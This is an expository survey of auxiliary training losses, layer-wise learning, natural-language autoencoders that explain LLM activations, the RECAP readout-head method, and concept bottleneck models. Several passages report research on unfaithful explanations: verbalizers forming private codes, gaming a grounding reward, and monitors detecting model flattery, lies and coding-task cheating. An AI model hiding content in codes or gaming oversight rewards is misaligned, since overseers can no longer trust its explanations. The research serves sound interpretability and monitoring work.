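Class separation helps when the new task uses the same classes. Kornblith and colleagues fitted new linear classifiers for the ImageNet categories using 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. Features from standard cross-entropy did worst in this test, and those with more separation did substantially better. The one dataset where slightly more separation consistently helped was a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet categories. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that well-separated features are "overfit" to the training classes,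 but not to the individual training images.

The damage was mostly in the last layers. Networks trained with different losses had similar representations through about the first two-thirds of their depth. After fine-tuning on the new datasets, the networks had average accuracies between 85.1% and 86.4% across all nine losses. A linear probe on the final representation uses the last layers unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can repair them. Bordes and colleagues studied another way to avoid the damage, which is to remove the last layers before transfer.

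Stronger data augmentation improved ImageNet accuracy with little change in R², so higher accuracy does not always require tighter classes. Kornblith and colleagues caution that their results come from moderately sized networks and datasets, and that training on many more classes might reduce the conflict.

### Classifiers on intermediate layers

Designers sometimes want the earlier layers to be readable too, so that a classifier partway through the network can classify easy images without running the remaining layers. They usually attach classifiers to intermediate layers and add their losses to the final classifier's loss, a method known as deep supervision. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017) found that adding one such classifier to a ResNet reduced the accuracy of its final classifier by up to 7%. The paper suggests that this happened because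 the early features became optimized for the nearby classifier at the expense of later layers.

Layer-wise training goes further. Each layer, or each module of several layers, learns only from its own auxiliary classifier, so the final loss no longer influences earlier layers. This takes less memory than ordinary end-to-end training because it stores only one module's activations at a time, while end-to-end training has to store every layer's activations to send error signals back through the network.

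In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) built networks this way one layer at a time. They trained each new layer together with an auxiliary classifier, froze the layer, and started the next one on top of it. The auxiliary classifier was either linear or had one or two extra convolutional layers before its linear part.

| Auxiliary classifier | CIFAR-10 test error | ImageNet error |
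|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11.7% | 41.9% |
| One extra layer | 9.6% | 34.3% |
| Two extra layers | 8.3% | 30.3% |

These networks also differed in size, and the last auxiliary classifier became part of the finished network, so some of the gain could come from extra capacity. Belilovsky and colleagues made a closer comparison by fitting linear probes to every layer of five-layer networks. With linear auxiliary classifiers, which train each layer to be as linearly readable as possible, probe accuracy rose fastest in the early layers but then leveled off. With deeper ones, it rose more slowly but was higher by the final layer.

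### What the early layers discard

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, divided a ResNet-32 into equal modules and trained each with a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. The more modules they used, the worse the finished network performed. Test error rose from 7.37% with end-to-end training to 24.59% with 16 modules, even though features in the early layers were much more linearly separable in the divided networks than in the one trained end to end.

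They then estimated how much information each layer kept about the image by training a decoder to reconstruct it from h, and about the label by training a convolutional network to predict it from h. A drop in this network's accuracy suggests that label information is missing, not just hard to read linearly.

With end-to-end training, information about the image decreased gradually with depth, while information about the label stayed about constant. When modules were trained separately, both fell sharply in the first few modules, and later modules could not recover the lost information. Making the network deeper, so that it used as much computation as a more complex method, hardly helped.

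Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With a linear classifier on every block, probe accuracy rose abruptly in the early layers and then plateaued. Test error was 10.1%, compared with 5.2% for end-to-end training. To test whether the later layers were failing to use what they received, Sakamoto and Sato kept the layers before the plateau and retrained the rest end-to-end. Error fell only to 9.2%, so most of the extra error came from the early layers.

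Additional depth helped little when networks were trained layer-wise with linear classifiers. Replacing an 11-layer VGG with a ResNet-50 lowered the error only from 10.7% to 10.1%, compared with a drop from 8.5% to 5.3% with end-to-end training.

Sakamoto and Sato use a two-dimensional example to show how a linear classifier can cause this loss. Class A points lie at distance 3 from the origin, mostly to the right, and class B points lie at distance 1, mostly to the left. A network with several layers could separate them perfectly by computing x² + y², which is 9 for class A and 1 for class B.

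Now suppose the first layer can only apply a matrix to the point (x, y), and learns from a linear classifier directly above it. The classes have different average horizontal coordinates, so that coordinate helps the classifier. In the vertical direction, each class has as many points above the origin as below, so their effects on the vertical weights cancel. That leaves only a penalty on the size of those weights, which shrinks them to zero. The point (0, 3) from class A and the point (0, 1) from class B then both become (0, 0), and no later layer can separate them.

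XOR is a simple example of the same problem. If a layer cannot compute the product x₁x₂, preserving x₁ or x₂ does not help its linear classifier, even if the next layer could have multiplied them. In end-to-end training, the final loss depends on what later layers do with the inputs, so the error signal can favor keeping both.

### Preserving information for later layers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, InfoPro, adds a term to each module's loss that penalizes it for losing information about the image:

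λ₁ × reconstruction error + λ₂ × classification loss

Small additional networks, discarded after training, compute both terms. The classification part uses a three-layer network instead of a linear classifier. The next table gives test errors for the ResNet-32. The middle row is DGL, an earlier method that has no reconstruction term and used the same kind of deeper classifier in this comparison. The InfoPro row uses a contrastive version of the classification loss, which pulls together images with the same label.

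| Method | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| DGL | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
| InfoPro | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

With eight modules, using either the deeper classifier or the reconstruction term reduced the error from about 21% to between 14% and 16%, and using both reduced it to about 11%. But with 16 modules, InfoPro's error was still more than five percentage points higher than that of end-to-end training.

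A layer can preserve all the information in its input by copying it, so preserving information is not enough to make a layer useful. Sakamoto and Sato rewarded every layer of a ResNet-18 for statistical dependence between its output and the original image. The measured dependence rose throughout training, as they intended, but test accuracy got worse. A weaker reward did not improve on ordinary layer-wise training. They attribute this to all the layers still having the same objective, whereas end-to-end training lets the middle and last layers develop different roles.

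In more recent methods, each auxiliary classifier is designed to resemble the rest of the network. AugLocal, introduced in *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024), builds the auxiliary network for each layer by copying the structure, but not the weights, of a few layers spaced evenly through the remaining network. Each layer then learns features that are useful to layers similar to those that will process them. With a ResNet-110 divided into 55 separately trained blocks, AugLocal had a test error of 6.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.4% for end-to-end training and 13.1% for the paper's own run of InfoPro. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 with 34 separately trained blocks had an error of 23.3%, compared with 22.7% end-to-end.

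Linear probes on these networks support the explanation that making early layers linearly readable harmed later layers. AugLocal's early layers were less linearly separable than those of other layer-wise methods, but its middle and final layers were more separable. As its auxiliary networks got deeper, the pattern of separability across its layers became more like that of end-to-end training.

In *Momentum Auxiliary Network for Supervised Local Learning*, Su, Cai and colleagues (2024) copy weights as well as structure. Each block's auxiliary network includes a slowly updated moving average of the next block's weights, plus a trainable correction. Adding this to InfoPro lowered the error of a ResNet-110 with 55 blocks from 13.2% to 9.8%. End-to-end training still had a much lower error of 5.4%.

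### When local classifiers do little harm

Local classifiers reduce accuracy only slightly when the network is split into a few modules, because each module then has enough layers to do a substantial part of the computation before its classifier is applied. With two modules, InfoPro trained a ResNet-101 to an ImageNet error of 21.9%, compared with 22.0% for end-to-end training, and used almost 40% less memory. Sufficiently deep auxiliary classifiers can also keep accuracy close to that of end-to-end training when every layer trains separately. Belilovsky and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG this way, with two extra layers in most of its auxiliary classifiers, and got an ImageNet error of 32.4%, compared with 32.1% end-to-end.

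The harm also depends on the network's architecture. *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax* (2018) reports that intermediate classifiers tend to make a ResNet worse but not a DenseNet, in agreement with the 2017 study of deep supervision. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block, so information that one layer drops may still reach later ones. This helps less when error signals cannot pass between modules. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, splitting a DenseNet into 16 modules with linear classifiers raised its error from 4.6% to 10.4%, while the same change raised a ResNet-110's error from 6.5% to 18.9%.

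An easy task may not need the information that early layers discard. Sakamoto and Sato trained LeNet-5, a small five-layer network, with a linear classifier on each layer. On handwritten digits, it performed about as well as the same network trained end-to-end, but on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, its error was 40.8%, compared with 37.5% for the end-to-end network.

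## Training language models to keep chosen content readable

Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds classifiers that keep chosen facts about the input readable while a language model continues to learn its ordinary task. Deep supervision and layer-wise training also add classifiers, but those predict the network's own task labels. RECAP was a response to problems that Dingeto found in a newer method of reading activations, which describes them in words.

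### Explanations scored by reconstruction

A linear probe can predict only the property it was fitted to predict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and outputs a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², on the reasoning that a text from which h can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in h.

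Both models start as copies of the model under study and first learn from summaries of ordinary texts. The reconstructor then trains by regression, and the verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when its explanations lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The finished pairs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30% to 40% after the summary stage.

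Some of these explanations capture content that affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the new rhyme was "mouse" or "house".

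But the loss does not require each statement in an explanation to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input in the explanations, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were right more often than details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention.

A better reconstruction score does not always mean a more useful explanation either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such pairs on the open model Qwen3-8B. They tested whether the explanations revealed when a book was written, or what technique the model might have used on a math problem. Scores on both tests rose quickly and then declined, while the reconstruction reward kept improving.

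### Testing individual claims

Dingeto used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B to measure how much the reconstruction depends on each claim in an explanation. A separate language model replaced one claim with a false alternative. Dingeto compared the reconstruction scores of the original and edited explanations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than 0.05.

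The original explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. That figure was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The score seems to come mostly from the general subject. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words left 4%.

Some of the 98% of claims counted as ungrounded may be true, because a true claim can be ungrounded if the rest of the explanation already implies it. In a control, the test recovered only 28% of the topics known to be present in the activation, so Dingeto treats the 2% figure as a lower bound. Many of the details may also have been missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts with an accuracy of about 6% after correction for guessing, compared with 18% for the general topic.

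The result also depends on the quality of the edits. A different editing model often rewrote nearby text along with the target claim, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

One possible remedy is to train the verbalizer to make better claims. When Dingeto rewarded it for grounding, the reward rose but the separate audit showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange sentences. Bazzani and Mossing had more success rewarding claims that another language model judged true and penalizing those it judged false. Fifty steps of this training at the end made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the explanations became vague when the same reward was applied throughout training.

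### Wording that only the paired reader understands

Dingeto built a synthetic setting from short template stories in order to know exactly what was true in each one. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation between these two parts, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation placed her at a market with a mirror. Its reconstruction score was 0.94. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words.

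This can happen because the two models train together. If the verbalizer writes "market" for a pattern of activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn "market" back into that pattern, the reward goes up whether or not the story contains a market. Dingeto calls such wording a private code, and it appeared in all five runs of standard training.

A reconstructor trained separately, without seeing the pair's explanations, served as a check. For the facts affected by codes, 53% to 89% of claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the new one. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

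Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their much larger autoencoders. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. These tests would expose a code based on phrasing or word order, but they could miss one in which "market" stands for a forest, since a translation would still describe a market. Some of their early runs without a warm start on summaries did degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

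### Adding readout heads to the model

RECAP changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. Dingeto attaches linear classifiers, called heads, to one hidden layer and trains everything together on

L = L_LM(θ) + w · L_heads(h(θ), y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L_LM is the usual cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The heads predict the chosen content y from the activations h(θ), and w sets how much their loss counts.

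In the stories, the designated content is the name, place and object. In ordinary text, the heads predict which of K chosen words occurred in the last 64 tokens and which token came eight positions earlier. A program can compute these labels from the text.

Dingeto also tried training the model without outside labels, by making its activations match their own reconstructions. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 2) and the explanation captures only the first number, so the reconstruction is (3, 0). The squared error is 4. The model can reduce the error to zero by changing its activation to (3, 0), which erases whatever the second number represented. This training removed readable content at every strength Dingeto tried, and newly fitted probes could not recover it. The model's next-token predictions did not get worse, so the removal did not show up in its ordinary loss. An outside label can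 discourage such erasure, because erasing the second number would raise the heads' loss if the label depended on it.

The heads also have to keep training with the model. In the stories, the original probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, even though the information was still there in a different form. Such changes may matter less when a large model gets only light fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained for one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, explaining almost as much of the variance.

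When the heads are trained with the model, they could together learn a shortcut that lowers the loss without making the content readable. Dingeto therefore bases every reported result on new probes fitted after training, not on the accuracy of the heads. For Pythia-160M, Dingeto fitted ridge regressions to 80% of a set of held-out text sequences and tested them on the rest.

### Results on synthetic stories

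The story models had eight layers and 256 activations per layer. In all five runs with RECAP, new probes read the designated facts with 100% accuracy. The next-token prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), so the probability of the correct token fell by about 0.1% of its value on average. The small increase is unsurprising, since three facts with at most 20 possible values each need little of a 256-number vector.

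Dingeto then trained new autoencoders on these models. The autoencoders stated the designated facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. RECAP did not stop the verbalizer from making claims about the activity and ending, which the activation could not contain. In one run, 706 of 800 such claims were false.

### Results on Pythia-160M

Dingeto then trained Pythia-160M further on 500 million tokens of ordinary text, with heads on its sixth layer. The table shows the AUROC of new probes that detect whether the chosen words are present. "Balanced" refers to a correction explained below.

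| Chosen words | Head loss | w | Added loss (nats) | AUROC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

For 64 words, the balanced version reduced the probability of the correct next token by about 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in loss, from three runs, was −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero. For 512 words, the probability fell by 13% to 18%. The layer's 768 activations have to represent these words along with everything else the model needs.

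The added loss for the unbalanced versions is less certain because the figures come from single runs. In another set of single runs with 64 words, the added loss was 0.027 nats at w = 0.3 but 0.052 nats at w = 0.1, although a smaller weight should not add more loss. At both weights, the new probe scored at most about 0.80, close to the control.

With 512 words and the unbalanced loss, the training log showed the heads' loss falling, but new probes showed that training had not made any of the words decodable. Most of the words are rare, so the heads could get a low loss by always predicting that the words were absent.

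If a word occurs in 1% of passages, a head that initially gives it a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 nats. Learning to predict 1% for every passage reduces the loss to 0.056 nats, even though the head's predictions still don't distinguish one passage from another.

Dingeto corrected this by weighting passages that contain a word in inverse proportion to how common the word is, up to a factor of 100. In the example, passages with the word count 100 times as much. The best constant answer is then close to one-half and has a loss of 1.38, the same as at the start, so the head can lower its loss only by distinguishing passages that contain the word from those that don't. With this change, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for all 512 words.

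One researcher ran these experiments, and the largest model trained this way has 160 million weights. They show the method can work on a small pretrained model, but it is unclear how the trade-off would change in a large one.

### Text explanations recover only part of the content

On Pythia-160M, the text explanations improved much less than they had on the stories. Dingeto trained autoencoders on the 64-word RECAP model and on the control, then checked 400 explanations for each. With RECAP, 44% of the words that the verbalizer listed as being in the recent text were correct, compared with 6% for the control. This figure ranged from 44% to 46% across three RECAP models. The explanations also recovered 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% for the control.

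The activation contained more information than the explanation conveyed. A new linear probe was correct on about 80% of the words it identified at the same rate of recovery. Dingeto then improved how the verbalizer received the activation and trained it to detect the words. A linear classifier could read the words from the verbalizer's own activations with a score of about 0.80, but only 56% to 63% of the words the verbalizer wrote were correct. A larger version did no better. The remaining losses therefore seem to occur when the verbalizer turns its internal state into text.

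Private codes also persisted. In the control, 48% of stated words were grounded but only 6% were true, a gap of 42 points. RECAP reduced the gap to 33 points.

A probe can instead check what the verbalizer writes. Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with designated words that were absent from the text, choosing the replacement that kept the reconstruction score highest. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word caused. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but only 0.51 on the control.

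The protection covers only words chosen in advance. For the next 64 most common words, which the heads had not trained on, a probe on the RECAP model did no better than one on the control, even when the false words were random (0.66 compared with 0.70). The words in this experiment are also visible in the input, so an overseer could check the claims by reading it. For something hidden, such as whether a model is trying to deceive a user, the method would need trustworthy labels, which are much harder to get.

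### Readable content the model may not use

RECAP's loss rewards the model for representing the designated content, but not for using it. When Dingeto replaced activations at the supervised layer to test their effect, the model's behavior changed by only about 0.003, so the model may hardly rely on the designated words.

The content also faded when the heads were removed. Dingeto continued training the 64-word model on next-token prediction alone and fitted new probes along the way. The table shows the AUROC for the more common and less common halves of the designated words, and how often a probe identified the token eight positions back.

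| Further steps | Common words | Less common words | Earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 250 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 17% |

After 2,000 steps, the word scores were close to the control's 0.77 and 0.79. Dingeto fitted new probes each time, so outdated probes did not cause the decline. It occurred both on new text of the original kind and on different text. Next-token prediction evidently did little to keep the words in this form. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of the content, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90 and an accuracy of 89% for the earlier token.

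Decodability and the needs of next-token prediction can also diverge in ordinary training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined 12 linguistic properties in two larger Pythia models. They used probes to find the directions that encode each property, then measured how sensitive the next-token loss was to small changes along them. If a property occupies k of a layer's d dimensions, a random set of directions of the same size would account for k/d of the total squared sensitivity on average. Their measure is

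log₂ [(observed share) / (k/d)]

minus the same quantity for a probe with scrambled labels. With 1,024 dimensions and a property that occupies one of them, an observed share of 1/256 gives a value of 2 before the subtraction.

Probe scores usually rose and then leveled off, but the loss's sensitivity to small changes in a property often peaked early and then declined. For parts of speech, sensitivity fell at one layer of the larger model while a probe could still read the property well. Sensitivity stayed above zero for most properties, so the loss still depended on them to some degree. This is only indirect evidence that a model relies on a property, but the same measurement on a RECAP model would show whether next-token prediction depends on the designated words at all.

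### Other auxiliary losses

Another way to make intermediate layers readable is to train every layer to predict the next token. Kerce (2026) combined this with an architecture that keeps information about individual tokens separate from information about their context. In ordinary language models, removing one component often has little effect because others compensate. In Kerce's models, removing a component had an effect 5 to 23 times larger than in models with the same architecture and a standard loss. An auxiliary loss like this can therefore change which components a model relies on to produce its output.

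It also changes the geometry of the layers. *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, another 2026 paper by Kerce, examined how evenly movements in different directions of a layer affect the predicted probabilities. Linear methods assume that these effects are fairly even. When they are not, a change meant to promote one word can also promote others. Applying the loss at every layer made the effects more even in the intermediate layers, but separating the two kinds of information helped more.

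Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied a case where the model's output hardly relied on the vectors being trained. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers questions about images. Before answering, it produces a series of vectors that training pushes toward the representation of the relevant part of the image. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the vectors' squared distance from that target. They trained five versions and fitted linear probes to predict the correct answer from the last of these vectors and from the later state that the model uses to produce its answer.

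| Version | Cosine similarity to target | Accuracy | Probe on trained vector | Probe on answer state | Change in accuracy with vectors set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | 32.5% | 69.1% | −2.6 |
| Noise added to inputs | 0.556 | 71.7% | 41.9% | 66.0% | −2.6 |
| Target loss removed partway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 33.0% | 64.9% | −1.1 |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 35.6% | 50.2% | 0.0 |
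| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 34.6% | 48.7% | +2.1 |

Across the five versions, those that matched the target more closely were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. This correlation depends on the two staged versions, which had the closest match and the lowest accuracy. The pattern does not hold among the other three, where the version with the poorest match was also the least accurate. The evidence that the model bypassed the vectors is stronger, because setting them to zero, adding noise or replacing them with vectors from another image never changed accuracy by more than about four points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra loss affected the answers mainly by changing weights shared with the rest of the computation.

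Readability can also improve without a training loss on the activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate "observer" role, which uses the same weights as the ordinary assistant. Afterward, every other monitoring method the paper tested worked better on the assistant on average, including activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Asking the assistant directly showed the largest improvement, with AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892.

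The cause of the improvement is uncertain. The training may have made the assistant's activations easier to read, its behavior easier to spot, or its answers about itself more accurate. The score of a separate model given only the transcripts rose from 0.828 to 0.848, the smallest gain, which suggests that more obvious behavior was not the main reason. Most methods got better at detecting flattery and lies told under pressure, but worse at detecting attempts to cheat on coding tasks, where the test had only 40 examples.

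## Networks constrained to use units people can interpret

RECAP's readout heads run alongside a language model's main computation, so the model's output doesn't have to depend on the content they keep readable. A designer can instead put readable units on the path from input to output. The designer can choose a concept for each unit in advance and train the unit to match it, or leave the meanings open and restrict the network's activations or weights so that people can more easily work out afterward what each unit does.

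### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept in a named list, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. To grade arthritis in a knee x-ray, for example, it might first judge whether there are bone spurs and how narrow the joint space is. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn an ordinary network into such a model by resizing one layer to have a unit for each concept and training each unit to match human labels for its concept.

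They compared three ways to train the two parts:

1. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, so f receives g's predictions only at test time.
2. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
3. Joint training fits both at once. The loss is the answer's loss plus λ times the concepts' loss.

One task was to grade 36,369 knee x-rays using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color. The x-ray grades run from 0 to 3, and the x-ray columns give the root-mean-square error. The standard network had no concept training, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

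| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays. On birds, it raised error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods. The concepts were much easier to read from the bottleneck units than from the standard network.

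Koh and colleagues also trained a network with an auxiliary loss that made its last layer predictive of the concepts. This network had the lowest error on birds, 16.2%. But like RECAP, it does not compute its answer from its concept predictions, so changing one of them has no effect on the answer.

In a bottleneck model, a doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can correct that score, and the model updates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values, the grade error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the lowest error once all ten had been replaced, because f was trained on true values.

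The bottleneck also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the joint bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute such as wing color appeared against many backgrounds in training.

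### Scores that carry more than their concept

A concept such as "has red wings" is either true or false, but its unit usually outputs a number that can take many values. This number can therefore carry extra information about the answer, a problem called leakage.

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings and share every other listed attribute, so the true concepts are the same for both. The encoder could still give "red wings" a probability of 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for the other. Both predictions are correct at a threshold of 0.5, but the next layer can separate the species with a cutoff of 0.85.

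Joint training can reward this. Lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.75 for half of these birds raises their average concept loss by about 0.12 nats. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds. The total loss would therefore rise by only about 0.001 nats, while telling the two species apart could lower the answer's loss by up to 0.69 nats.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

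I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c holds the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ holds the numerical scores, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, one bit of uncertainty about the species remains given the yes-or-no concepts, and none remains given the scores, so the leakage is one bit.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training x-ray models with only one concept each. They compared each model with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The table shows the grade error for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

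| Concepts used | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Eighth only | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Tenth only | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with only the tenth concept as with all ten, although that concept's true value provides little information about the grade. The unit for that concept must therefore have carried much more information about the grade than the concept itself does. The other two methods' results were much closer to those obtained with the concept's true values.

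Leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the encoder is finished before anything is trained to predict the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a dataset that contained neither digit. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, although the true concept labels were always "no" and could support only 50%.

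This worked because a score also depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and these differences happened to correlate with whether the digit was odd. The scores could therefore help tell odd digits from even ones without the encoder being trained to do so.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent variables and labeled each example "yes" if at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained model concept units for only two of the variables. The signs of those two determine the label when they match, but leave "yes" and "no" equally likely when they differ. The signs differ in half of the "yes" examples and half of the "no" examples, so a predictor using only the signs would give tied scores to a quarter of all yes-no pairs. Counting each tie as half correct gives an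 AUROC of 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third variable.

Adding an unlabeled third unit did not fix this. The unit did not consistently represent the missing variable, and it sometimes carried information about the other two. Mahinpei and colleagues also used a different task, with digits, to test a method that makes concept representations uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from the parts of the representation assigned to the others, because uncorrelated variables can depend on each other.

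Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on is a stronger remedy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats models that do this as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no units could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. Ten such units can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images. Rounding limits the information each unit can carry, but several units together may still reveal more than their names suggest.

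In a bottleneck model, the input affects the answer only through the concept units. These units can also carry information that their names don't describe, which is called leakage.

### Models with a side channel

A list of concepts may also leave out something the answer depends on. Many newer models therefore add a side channel, which passes other information from the input directly to the part that predicts the answer. This usually improves accuracy, but part of the computation then bypasses the named concepts, and in the extreme case the model could make its predictions without using the concepts at all.

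*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model depends on its side channel by running the model twice on each input. One run is normal, and the other replaces the side channel's output with a value that is the same for every input, such as the average output. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two runs give the same answer. The score depends only on the final answers, so the side channel can shift the model's probabilities without lowering the score.

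The experiments covered five kinds of model and two tasks. One task was to predict whether people in celebrity photographs were labeled male, young or attractive, using other attributes such as hair color. The other was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as the concepts. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task when their predictor could have computed the sum from the concepts alone.

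The remedy, SIS regularization, adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two runs' predictions. It made the models less dependent on the side channel and more responsive to corrected concepts. The drop in accuracy can be small. For a model with a linear predictor on the celebrity photographs, the most accurate regularized version scored 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate unregularized version. The regularized version's largest weights for predicting "young" were on named concepts such as gray hair, while many of the unregularized version's largest weights were on unnamed side-channel units.

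That loss of 0.19 points applies to the most accurate settings, and a stronger penalty can lower accuracy further. On the addition task, models with linear predictors were accurate only when they depended completely on the side channel, and those that didn't use it were very inaccurate. As in the XOR example, a linear predictor needs combinations of the concepts, and here only the side channel can supply them. A model may therefore need its side channel even when its concepts contain all the necessary information. With more flexible predictors, regularized models did well on addition without using the side channel.

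### Concepts in a large language model

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with 8 billion weights that applies a similar design to text. The model is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report that followed in June, describes how the company built it.

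A bottleneck for general text needs far more than ten or a hundred concepts. Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a labeling model and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of training text.

The concepts come at the end of the network, between the transformer's last layer and the layer that scores possible tokens. According to Guide Labs' code documentation, the model replaces the transformer's output with

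known features + unknown features + ε

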